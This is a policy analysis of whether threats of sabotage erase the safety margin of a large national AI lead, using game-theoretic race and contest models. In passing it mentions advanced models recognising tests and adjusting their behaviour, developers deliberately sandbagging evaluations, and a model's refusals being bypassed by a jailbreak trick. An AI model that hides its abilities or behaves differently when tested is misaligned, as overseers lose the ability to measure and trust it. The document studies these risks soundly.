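# Whether threats of sabotage erase the safety margin of a large AI lead

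## What a lead can buy and how sabotage could take it away

A developer or state far ahead of its rivals in artificial intelligence (AI) could in principle slow down, use part of its lead to make its systems safe, and still finish first. The main objection is that a large lead gives rivals a reason to attack once they can see it. The leader would then have to keep going at full speed or spend the time it had gained on protecting itself. A third view is that the danger of attack could force the leader to slow down.

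The argument is mostly about AI that does not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence would far exceed them. The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short, because AGI could speed up the research that produces its successors, a feedback loop called an intelligence explosion. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) name three dangers for a country racing to build superintelligence: a rival may get there first, the race may end in war, and people may lose control of the systems they build. A government that fears coming second has a reason to hurry, which makes losing control more likely.

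### A state twelve months ahead

Suppose one state is twelve months ahead of its only serious rival, and its government is considering a six-month pause for safety work. The twelve months are its *lead*, the time the rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. A *pause* is a halt or marked slowing of capability development while safety work goes on. If the rival keeps up its pace, the leader comes out of the pause six months ahead. The plan therefore fits within the leader's *safety margin*, the part of the lead it can spend on safety work before the rival overtakes it. The alternative is *racing*, which means developing as fast as possible at the expense of safety work.

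Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described something very close to this in *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay from *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought the leader might have to delay by six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move a large fraction of its computing power to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He thought a two-year lead would leave room for this and a two-month lead would leave no margin. A twelve-month lead falls between the two and is more comfortable than the present one. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) treats a US lead of 12 to 24 months as a policy goal and puts the lead at the time of writing at "at least several months".

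Some safety work need not delay a large project, which can build and test at once. But alignment researchers need the same chips and often the same people as everyone else in the project, and some of their questions take a long time to answer. As Rendall and colleagues point out, trainers reward a system for what it does and mostly do not know why it does it. Many different goals can produce the same good behavior, and the most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes adjust their behavior. Developers therefore cannot rely on passed tests alone and have to study a system more closely before they build a stronger one on top of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have helped little because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He believes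 today's models are strong enough to do so, and he estimates that "an extra year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei calls what he wants "pacing" and says it does not mean halting training. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, defines pacing as deliberately running frontier research and development below its maximum speed while AI deployment continues. In this report, pacing counts as a pause if it markedly slows development, but not if it only adds some checks.

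Subtracting a six-month pause from a twelve-month lead gives only a crude estimate of the lead that remains, and the true figure may well be higher because some rivals make much of their progress by following the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese AI companies to cyclists riding in another rider's slipstream, because they train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation) and adopt methods that others have already proved. The article estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow. Rivals like these would lose some of their speed when the leader slowed. If following supplied half of a rival's speed, a six-month pause would shorten the lead by about three months. The rival probably wouldn't slow right away, though. If it started twelve months behind, it might still have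 much of the leader's published work to catch up on, and would slow only as it got close.

A leader may also be able to regain the time it loses by pausing. Parrack estimates that a leading US company with about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. At that rate, each month of full-speed work adds roughly nine tenths of a month to the lead, so the leader would recover six lost months in about seven. He adds that rushing also causes delays, since failed training runs and forced stops have already set at least one company back by weeks to months. Together, these points suggest that the pause would do little lasting harm to the lead, so long as nobody interferes.

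### Sabotage, and how theft differs from it

*Sabotage* is deliberate action that sets back another's AI project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a range of such actions in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The least visible is covert interference, in which an insider or hacker spoils a model's training so that the model performs poorly and its makers may not know why. They liken it to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant. A state that needs faster results could openly launch a cyberattack on a data center's power or cooling. It could also attack the data center physically, though the three think this is probably unnecessary. In dire circumstances, it could widen the conflict and threaten targets unrelated to AI.

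If the state with a twelve-month lead takes its planned six-month pause, an attack that delays it by a further four months leaves it two months ahead, while one that delays it by eight leaves it two months behind. Only the delay that the attack adds to the pause reduces the lead, and that may be shorter than the outage itself. If a cyberattack shuts down the training cluster for four months while the leader is not training anything new, the leader may lose very little, unless its safety researchers needed those machines. Covert damage is worse in this respect, because the leader may discover it only after the pause, when it resumes work on a corrupted model.

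Theft differs from sabotage, although the same spies may do both. A thief copies the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that hold the model's abilities) or the methods behind them. Theft speeds up the rival, while sabotage slows the leader, and either can close a twelve-month gap. A successful theft immediately puts two states at the frontier, one of which may care less about safety. Situational Awareness describes a scenario in which China steals an automated AI researcher, starts its own intelligence explosion and overtakes the United States by taking fewer precautions. Successful sabotage halts progress at the frontier for a while, and the rival still has to catch up through its own work. Sabotage can therefore destroy the leader's lead and still leave humanity more time. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, count theft among the things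 that make racing worse because it puts more competitors at the frontier.

Defenses against theft and sabotage overlap only partly. Vetting staff and hardening networks help against both thieves and covert saboteurs, while a bunker protects against missiles but does nothing to stop copying. A pause could help against theft because, Parrack argues, it would give US companies time to secure their systems against foreign intelligence services. He doesn't consider a lead real if a rival can copy it overnight.

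### Firms and states

An AI "race" can be between companies or between states. Companies compete for customers, investors and staff, and they too face pressure to cut corners. OpenAI's Charter warns of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", a line that *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes in support of joint safety research among companies. But the US government can bind all American companies to the same rules and prosecute a firm that breaks into a competitor's data center. Most arguments about sabotage concern states because they have no such authority above them and they have intelligence services and missiles.

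A firm's lead also differs from a state's lead. If the leading American company pauses and the second does not, the first may lose its place while the American lead over China hardly changes. If the government makes every American company pause, the companies keep their order but the national lead shrinks. Amodei bases his plan on this difference. Companies in democratic countries would agree on limits among themselves, with government help where the law stands in the way, and governments would separately seek agreement with authoritarian states. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports his view that the lead over China limits how far the democracies can slow down by themselves. The same article reports that Donald Trump opposes any slowdown because he thinks the United States must not lose that lead.

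A state may attack a private company, which cannot retaliate against a foreign government and has only limited means of protecting itself. A government running its own project would control both the decision to pause and the means of defense. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the leaders of such a project keep the option of abandoning the goal of building AGI quickly, with emergency pause procedures already in place, in case they find that they cannot do it safely.

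### Three answers

One answer to the objection is that the safety margin survives sabotage. Attacks take resources and are risky for the rival, they may do limited damage, and a leader with enough of a head start can continue its safety work despite them. In Situational Awareness, the plainest statement of the hope behind this answer, Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be far enough ahead to "cash in" parts of its lead for safety.

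The same essay also contains the best reason to doubt it. Aschenbrenner expects a limited period before some state pulls irreversibly ahead, during which the others have a strong incentive to disable its computing clusters. A six-month pause lengthens that period by six months. On the second answer, then, the threat uses up the margin, because the leader either races to get through the dangerous period or pays for defense. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, and burying the centers deep underground would help push the cost of a project to several hundred billion dollars. The money spent on concrete would otherwise have bought chips, and safety researchers would have to compete for what remained.

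The third answer is that the threat makes the leader pause. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt, describe how AI development could stay slow because states threaten to sabotage one another's progress. The best-known proposal of this kind is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Barnett and Scher do not endorse the arrangement and rate its risk of war as high.

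The same threat of sabotage could make a leader speed up or pause, depending on whether the leader's actions affect the rival's decision to attack. If the rival would strike any state that was far enough ahead, even one that had paused, then pausing doesn't protect the leader and only leaves it exposed for longer. If the rival would strike only a leader that kept advancing, then pausing avoids the attack and also gives the leader time for safety work. A government has to guess which kind of rival it faces, and the rival has reasons to mislead it.

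The threat of sabotage can shrink the safety margin even if no attack occurs. If the leader believes its rival could set it back by eight months and will not accept any risk of coming second, it can plan on less than four months of safety work, which rules out the six-month pause. A leader willing to go by averages could still pause if it put the chance of attack at one in four, because its expected loss would be two months. Barnett and Scher make the corresponding point about the third answer, that the threat alone could be enough to keep progress slow. A period without attacks is therefore hard to interpret, because the threats may have had no effect or may have worked so well that nobody had to carry one out.

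### What the answer turns on

Whether threats of sabotage erase the safety margin of an AI lead depends on how large the lead is, how visible it is, how long an attack delays the leader, what the attacker loses by attacking, and how the leader responds.

The effect of sabotage depends on how large the lead is relative to the delay. If a state plans to pause for six months, an eight-month setback ruins the plan when its lead is twelve months, but still leaves it ten months ahead after the pause when its lead is twenty-four months. But a larger lead also provokes rivals more, especially during an intelligence explosion, when Situational Awareness says even a few months could be decisive, so it is not obvious that a larger lead always gives a larger safety margin.

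Both sides also have to estimate the lead and may get it wrong. Rendall and colleagues note that AI capabilities, unlike planes or missiles, are hard to count. Barnett and Scher warn that a developer can make its model underperform on tests on purpose, and that no one yet has a method for establishing the most a model can do. Secrecy might spare the leader an attack, since the rival cannot react to a lead it has not noticed. But it would also hide the pause, so a worried rival could not tell that the leader had slowed down.

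Researchers have not settled how much delay an attack would cause. Rendall and colleagues find it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's program. Barnett and Scher argue that the threat can hold a leader back only if the rival can notice dangerous progress and disrupt it in less time than the leader needs to gain a decisive advantage. Attempting an attack could have enormous consequences, since the two leading states, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons.

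The leader's response can change the result again. The leader can repair the damage, or it can retaliate and delay the rival by as many months as it lost, which would restore the lead but risk a wider conflict. It can also try to remove the motive for an attack. Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States wait until it is clearly going to win, then offer China noninterference and a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in return for agreeing to safety rules and nonproliferation. The offer is meant partly to prevent last-ditch sabotage. The timing is difficult because the rival may have the most reason to strike when the leader is sure of winning.

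## Race models in which a large lead pays for safety

People who want a large lead mostly argue for it by describing what would happen without one. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner writes that "every month of lead will matter for safety". He argues that if the United States and China were level, both would rush through the intelligence explosion for fear of coming second, while each kept inventing weapons that upset the military balance. He thinks even a narrow American win in such a race would probably be "pyrrhic".

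He puts his hope in a lead because he doesn't expect a treaty to hold. He argues that arms control in the 1980s could last because both superpowers kept thousands of warheads, so a cheat who built some more would still have faced certain retaliation. An agreement between equals in AI would lack that protection. If a few months' head start is decisive, a state that secretly restarted its program could win everything. He is probably right that this makes such an agreement fragile. But if those few months are decisive, a leader that wants to stay decisively ahead must also keep them in reserve, so it can't use its whole lead for safety.

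Anthropic makes the more everyday argument that when Chinese companies are close behind, American ones feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments hesitate to make safety rules for fear of falling behind. Its evidence is mostly about the Chinese companies' carelessness. In 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluation results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when a common trick for getting past refusals was used, compared with 8 percent for American comparison models. Those figures are a reason to want the United States ahead, but they don't show that an American company would use a longer lead to be careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in holding its Chinese competitors back.

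In Anthropic's preferred scenario, China has no models comparable to America's 2028 models until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic calls this lead "critical breathing room", by which it means time for democracies to set the rules for AI, and it doesn't commit anyone to a pause. It expects the lead to make China more willing to cooperate on safety, and describes the American advantage as "a powerful deterrent to aggression". Aschenbrenner warns of nearly the opposite, that rivals will try to disable the leader's computing clusters. The two may have in mind rivals with different expectations. A state that expects to live alongside a stronger America has good reason not to provoke it, while one that expects to be permanently overpowered has much less to lose.

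Neither argument tells a government how much safety a lead of a given size would buy.

### How much safety a lead buys

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a simple race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

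A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds another winning. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the rival has to cut its own safety below *s* − Δ. It then wins, and its AI works with a probability just under *s* − Δ, so that is the most it can get from overtaking. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s* and the rival gets 1 − *e* when it does, which comes to *s*(1 − *e*). The rival is therefore content to stay behind as long as

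*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

A leader that will win anyway wants its AI to work, so it chooses as much safety as the rival will tolerate. Since safety can't exceed 1, the leader's level is min(1, Δ/*e*). Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of Δ = 0.3 and *e* = 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5. The rival would have to cut its own safety to 0.2 to catch up, which would be worth 0.2 to it. Staying behind is also worth 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4), so the rival gains nothing by catching up. If the leader chose 0.7, the rival could win with safety of almost 0.4, while staying behind would be worth only 0.28, so it would overtake. At this value of *e*, a lead of 0.6 or more gives full safety.

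If full precautions take twelve months longer than none, a lead of 0.3 is 3.6 months. Yet the leader in the example spends six months on safety and still wins, because the rival won't give up all its own precautions to get ahead. At *e* = 1 the rival would, and the leader could spend only 3.6 months on safety, so the rival's attitude matters as much here as the size of the lead.

Δ/*e* is the highest safety level that a lead allows. If both teams choose simultaneously, any level from 0.3 to 0.5 is stable in the example, meaning that neither team gains by changing only its own choice (a Nash equilibrium). But the lower levels are stable only if the rival is prepared to win with so little safety that it would rather lose, so it is reasonable to pick the top of the range.

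Most leads in this race are too small for the leading team to choose full safety. If both teams' capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 0.6, the average lead is 0.2, and with enmity of 0.6 the chance of disaster is two thirds. Widening the range to 1.2 makes large leads more common and lowers the chance of disaster to about 42 percent.

The model also shows that more information can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own. The risk is 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both. A team that knows neither capability gains only a slightly better chance of winning by cutting safety, and it takes on extra danger even where it would have won anyway. A leader that can see a rival just behind it has to respond by cutting safety. However,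 the harm comes from leads that everyone knows are small. When everyone can see a large lead, the rival gives up and the leader is free to be careful. Revealing a large lead does no harm in this model, because the rival can respond only by cutting its own safety.

### A leader that lets its rival catch up

Those teams each make one decision before the race ends, whereas real developers can slow down, watch what a rival does and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, analyze a race between two firms that can adjust their pace in this way. They think the analysis might also apply to the United States and China.

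Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from zero (a full pause) to one (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed *g* that is slower than racing. Disaster cannot happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The chance of disaster per unit of time (the hazard) never falls as the firm moves further above the threshold, and usually rises.

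Only the leader's position affects the hazard, so a leader can remove the danger by pausing until the safety threshold catches up. If the threshold rises at half of racing speed, a leader that starts at the threshold and races for a year must then pause for a full year, and its existing models stay dangerous in the meantime. When safety is too far behind, the leader in this model never pauses. This is a problem for a plan to race first and use the lead for safety later, because the best time to pause may pass during the race.

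In what Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the rival races until it catches up. The leader may race a little longer too, but then it pauses or follows the threshold, and once the firms are level near the threshold, both follow it. The leader therefore gives up its lead. If it is twelve months ahead, it could stand still for twelve months before a rival at full speed drew level, or work at half speed for twenty-four. It accepts this because the model has no finish line. Both firms keep earning profits as long as they avoid disaster, and being first never decides the competition. The model fits Anthropic's view of the competition fairly well, since Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line. It fits Aschenbrenner's view much less well, because he expects the first state with superintelligence to gain complete dominance.

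Whether the firms race or pace depends on how the hazard compares with what they would earn by going faster. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate, *β*. Racing adds 1 − *g* more capability per unit of time than following the threshold. If both firms race, each one's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If one firm slows down alone, it loses growth of (1 − *g*)*α*, because the rival's progress hurts it either way. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two numbers with the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make perpetual racing from the threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the real, changing one. They find three regions:

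- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), both firms racing is an equilibrium, and two firms level at the threshold can't sustain permanent pacing.
- From there up to (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not.

In the middle region, the two firms can get stuck in a race that both would prefer to avoid. In one worked example, *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, so the region runs from 0.5 to 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 falls inside it. Suppose a firm is at the threshold with a small lead. If it expects the rival to catch up and then slow down too, it does better by slowing down. If it expects the rival to keep racing regardless, slowing down until the rival catches up earns 0.3396 per unit of its present profit, while racing at once earns 0.3448, about 1.5 percent more, so it races. The lead and the danger are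 the same in both cases, so the leader's choice depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up.

Faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favor pacing, but secrecy works against it. In an extension of the model, firms see each other's progress only when they deploy a model, after a fixed delay. A firm that is supposed to follow the threshold can then race in secret, and by the time its rival notices, it has a lead of (1 − *g*) times the delay. With a six-month delay and *g* = 0.5, that lead is three months, which the rival can't recover by racing in reply. Pacing therefore survives any delay when the hazard is high enough, fails at any delay when the hazard is low, and survives only a short enough delay in between. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator working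 inside the company.

This result is compatible with the earlier one that information makes races more dangerous, because firms use the information differently in the two models. Armstrong and colleagues fix capabilities in advance, so a leader who knows them learns only how much competitive pressure it faces from its rival. Here capabilities change, and seeing them lets each firm punish the other for speeding up.

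### When a state would rather pause

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that limit and ask when a state would halt work on superintelligence out of self-interest. In their model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. If the winner raced, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, a figure that Roussel and colleagues take loosely from surveys of AI researchers. If the winner paused, there is no such risk. A state gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − *W* if the other side wins safely, where *W* is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, each state loses *C*, which can be much larger than 1.

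A contest function turns the gap between the states into chances of winning. If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/*σ*)),

where *σ* measures uncertainty about the technology. With *σ* = 0.1, a leader with no lead wins half the time and one with a lead of 0.3 wins 95 percent of the time. Pausing while the other side races costs a state 0.15 of its relative capability.

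From this it is possible to work out how bad a catastrophe has to be before the leader pauses. Write *s* for the safety of a racing state (0.85) and *B* for (1 − *s*)/*σ*. If the rival is pausing, the leader pauses too when

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

If the rival is racing, the leader pauses only when

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (exp(*B*) − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

Both conditions contain 1 − *P*, the leader's chance of losing when the two sides behave alike. As the lead grows, that chance shrinks and the leader needs less fear of catastrophe to make it pause. For the rival's thresholds *P* takes the place of 1 − *P*, so they rise. With *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, the formulas give these values:

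| Lead (Δ) | Leader pauses if the rival pauses | Leader pauses even if the rival races | Rival pauses if the leader pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *C* of 1.59 or more | *C* of 8.86 or more | *C* of 1.59 or more |
| 0.1 | 0.39 or more | 4.31 or more | 2.79 or more |
| 0.2 | any cost | 1.35 or more | 3.56 or more |
| 0.3 | any cost | any cost | 3.93 or more |

With a lead of 0.3, the leader pauses whatever the rival does. That lead is twice what the leader loses by pausing, as when a leader twelve months ahead pauses for six. If the harm from catastrophe is set at 2, the rival races anyway, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. The paused leader still wins about 82 percent of the time. A catastrophe now requires the rival to win and then lose control, which happens in about 2.7 percent of cases, compared with 15 percent if both had raced. This is probably the clearest example in these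 models of a lead making safety possible, since the leader can pause alone and still most likely finish first.

Evenly matched states are in a harder position, and they race if the harm from a catastrophe is below 1.59. Between 1.59 and 8.86, each would pause if it trusted the other to pause, and race otherwise. Agreement is easier when the winner's prize (*W*) is smaller or uncertainty about the technology (*σ*) is greater. Either lowering *W* to 0.7 or raising *σ* to 0.2 reduces the lower threshold to about 0.8.

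No real pause is likely to work as well as the one in this model, which removes all the danger for a small fixed loss. The model also ends the race as soon as one side has superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues admit that a beaten rival might still build its own superintelligence, in which case winning carefully would protect the leader less. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The algebra is correct, but the weak point is *C*. Nobody can measure it, and a government that is sure it can control its AI will hardly care how large *C* is.

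### When a shared catastrophe cancels out

In December 2025 a finance economist had reached almost the opposite conclusion. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, starts from a standard result about investment, that a company facing great uncertainty often does best to wait. He asks why the United States and China are speeding up instead. In his model two states compare deploying AGI first with letting the other do it. The AI works safely with probability *π*, which improves the longer the states wait. It is worth *V*, costs *I* to build, and causes worldwide ruin costing each side *D* if it fails. In a race where the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

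first to deploy: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

second: −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected loss from ruin is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Going first is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however bad the ruin would be.

Suppose *π* = 0.8, *I* = 1 and *D* = 20. A state wants to be first if the AI is worth more than 1.25, but deploying it has a positive expected value only above 6.25. Between those values, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", both states rush to deploy an AI that each expects to make it worse off. If *D* doubles to 40, the region's upper limit rises to 11.25 and its lower limit stays at 1.25. A frightening accident would therefore not slow the race just by convincing governments that the danger was greater. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the same change of mind makes states pause.

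Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. Holding back protects nobody in his model of an AGI race, but in a nuclear standoff a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger reason to hold back.

Both models assume that a catastrophe would harm everyone, but they differ over whether a state's own restraint makes one less likely. Tan assumes that if one side holds back, the other immediately deploys an equally dangerous system, so the chance of ruin is 1 − *π* either way. In the moratorium model, a leader that holds back will probably still win, and with a safer AI. In the example above, holding back cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15 percent to 2.7 percent, so the leader's decision takes into account how bad a catastrophe would be. The same is true in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because the frontier stops advancing when the leader stops.

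Tan's assumption fits two states that are about equally close to AGI but, as he acknowledges, not a leader whose rival needs another twelve months. He writes that if reliable monitoring shows the rival won't be able to deploy for a long time, the leader can ignore the pressure to go first and wait until deployment is worthwhile regardless of the race. In that situation, his model is consistent with the case for a large lead. However, he expects the pressure to return near the end of the race, because a state that sees the other about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system in self-defense.

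He also shows how a belief in one's own caution can make things worse. Suppose a state thinks its AI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. The harm from ruin no longer cancels out and now favors going first. With the other numbers unchanged, the state would deploy even an AI that was worth nothing to it, to stop the rival from deploying a riskier one. Anthropic and Aschenbrenner both want the United States ahead partly because they expect China to be less careful. A state with a long lead can hold that belief and still take time over safety, but in a close race the belief becomes a reason to hurry.

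A cost that falls only on the state that deploys also does not cancel out. Tan suggests requiring developers to put up money and lose it if they deploy an AI without independent safety certification. In the example, a private penalty of 10 for an unsafe AI would raise the value at which a state wants to go first from 1.25 to 3.75. An attack aimed only at whichever state was racing would also be a private cost, though Tan doesn't consider such an attack.

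### No attacks in any of the four

In all four of these models, a rival can overtake the leader but can't attack it or set it back. Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only their level of safety. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's choose only their own speed, and the paper mentions sabotage just once, in its survey of earlier work. States in the moratorium model choose whether to race or pause, and states in Tan's choose when to deploy.

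In the simplest model, an attack that shrinks the lead can also reduce the leader's safety. Suppose the leader has Δ = 0.3 and *e* = 0.6, and the rival can take 0.1 off the leader's capability before the teams choose their safety. The lead falls to 0.2 and the leader's safety falls from 0.5 to one third. The rival is worse off too, because the leader still wins and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. Even if attacking has no other drawback, the rival benefits only if the attack takes off more than 0.42, enough to put the rival well ahead. Against a lead of 0.6, the attack would have to take off more than 0.84.

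## Contest models in which the leader can be attacked

Economists have also studied competitors who can damage each other, usually with promotions, lobbying or sport in mind. They call a competition a *contest* when everyone spends effort to win a prize and the losers don't get their effort back. Sabotage in a contest is effort spent on lowering someone else's performance. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) surveys this work and describes how a contestant decides how much to sabotage. The contestant keeps adding sabotage until a little more would no longer be worth the effort. The benefit of that extra sabotage is the increase in the contestant's chance of winning multiplied by the gap in value between winning and losing, so a wider gap leads to more sabotage. This first result is worrying for AI, where many people expect the gap to be enormous.

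### Sabotage among two and among ten

Adding contestants weakens the incentive to sabotage. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, calls sabotage a "small number" phenomenon. Working harder improves a contestant's chances against everyone, while sabotage improves them only against the victim. All the other contestants also benefit from the sabotage, without putting any effort into it.

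A simple example shows how quickly this matters. Suppose that each contestant's chance of winning is its share of the total output, and that all of them start with an output of 1. One contestant can either add 0.3 to its own output or take 0.3 off one rival's. Its chance of winning rises by the following amounts, in percentage points:

| Contestants | Gain from more work | Gain from sabotage |
|---|---|---|
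| 2 | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.3 |

Sabotage is the better use of effort against a single opponent but already the worse one against two, and the opponent who isn't attacked then gains the same 3.7 points as the saboteur. Chowdhury and Gürtler report simulations of large contests in which nobody sabotages anyone.

The AI race has several leading companies but only two leading states, so the danger of sabotage is greatest between the states. The number of competitors also affects what a state would attack. If China disabled the leading American company's computing cluster while two other American companies were a few weeks behind, it would mostly help those two. To erase the American lead, it would have to attack all three companies or something they all depend on. As Chowdhury and Gürtler point out, the free-rider problem disappears when one act of sabotage harms every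 opponent.

Sabotage between two contestants may also make the victim work harder. *Nice guys don't always finish last* (Klunover, 2020) gives an example with a prize of 80, in which each side's chance of winning is again its share of the total. Without sabotage, each side works 20 and wins half the time. If only one side is willing to use sabotage, it destroys 2 units of the other's work. The victim then works 22 and still wins half the time. Konrad likewise finds that sabotage may raise total lobbying effort.

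An AI leader that responded like this would race harder because of the threat. But Chowdhury and Gürtler describe an opposite, discouragement effect, in which people who expect sabotage work less because some of their work will be wasted. In Klunover's example, the victim suffers a fixed loss and can make it up. Slowing down makes more sense if an attack instead makes every further unit of progress harder to achieve, or if progress attracts the attack.

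### Why the strongest contestant attracts the attacks

When there are three or more contestants, a saboteur has to choose whom to attack. Chen (2003), in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, finds that abler people attract more attacks. If only one person can be promoted and one colleague looks likely to win, sabotaging anyone else achieves very little. Chowdhury and Gürtler compare this to a puzzle about a three-person gunfight, where the best shot may not have the best chance of surviving because the other two aim at him first.

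With only two contestants, each can sabotage only the other, but the weaker one may still sabotage more. In a model by Deutscher and colleagues (2013), which Chowdhury and Gürtler discuss, the weaker contestant gains less from its own work and so turns to sabotage instead. This seems plausible for a state that is far behind in AI and can't get the chips to catch up.

In Chen's model, though, whether a contestant is an obvious target depends on its ability at the work relative to its ability at sabotage. A state that led in AI and also had the best hackers would therefore be a less obvious target than a state with the same lead and weaker hackers.

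Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, studies how sabotage affects the leader's chances of winning. In his model, three or more contestants choose how hard to work and how much to sabotage each rival, and luck also affects the result. In the simplest case, each unit of sabotage destroys the same amount of output, and the cost of sabotage depends only on a contestant's total sabotage. If every contestant then sabotages every rival, they all have the same chance of winning, however much their abilities differ.

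To prove this, suppose Ann has a better chance of winning than Bob. Carol can then gain by moving a little of her sabotage from Bob to Ann, which takes no extra effort. She will keep doing this until Ann and Bob have equal chances.

In one of Münster's examples, a leader faces two rivals for whom the same work costs 1.6 times as much. The leader produces 160 units and each rival produces 100. Each rival destroys 50 of the leader's units, and the leader destroys 40 of each rival's, so all three end up with 60. Each then wins a third of the time, provided luck plays a large enough part for these choices to be stable.

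That is the largest advantage the two rivals can cancel completely, because at that point they already aim everything they have at the leader. If the advantage is larger, the leader keeps the best chance of winning despite these attacks.

Equal chances also change who wants to compete. The most able contestant works hardest but wins no more often than the others, so under fairly common assumptions about costs it gains the least from taking part. Münster shows that the most able may then stay out, and one of the least able is certain to win. A capable and careful AI company might likewise leave the frontier to others. But a state that expects its rival to dominate it can't really stay out, because it would still suffer the consequences of losing.

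### Ahead, but still within reach

Those contests have a single round. *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments* (Gürtler and Münster, 2010) analyzes a contest with two rounds, which is closer to a race in which everyone can see who is leading halfway. In each round, each of three players can move one step forward at no cost and can also pay a small amount to push one rival one step back. Whoever is in front after the second round wins, and ties are broken at random.

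Before the last round, the leader's prospects depend heavily on how far ahead it is and of whom:

| Leader's position | Attacks on the leader | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| One step ahead of two level rivals | Both rivals | 0 |
| One step ahead of one rival, with the third far behind | Rarely | More than 99% |
| Two steps ahead of two level rivals | Both rivals | 50% |
| Three or more steps ahead | None | 100% |

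A small lead can be worse than no lead. The leader in the first row would have done better to be level with the others. A big enough lead is safe, as in the last row, where nobody attacks because it wouldn't change the result.

The second row most resembles the United States and China. It is only partly reassuring, because the leader's safety depends on its willingness to sabotage the rival. The rival rarely attacks because the leader will probably attack at the same time, which would leave the rival behind whether or not it attacked. If the leader had ruled out sabotage, the rival would attack, the two would finish level, and the leader would win half the time.

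If all three players start level, there is an equilibrium in which nobody moves in the first round, even though moving is free, because anyone who stepped forward would be the target in the second round and lose for certain. Gürtler and Münster acknowledge other equilibria, including one in which everybody works in the first round and nobody attacks. They think that one is less likely because the player in front is the obvious person to attack when rivals can't agree on a target. In another case, the two front-runners concentrate their early attacks on the third player, who is one step behind, to eliminate him.

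### What the leader can do

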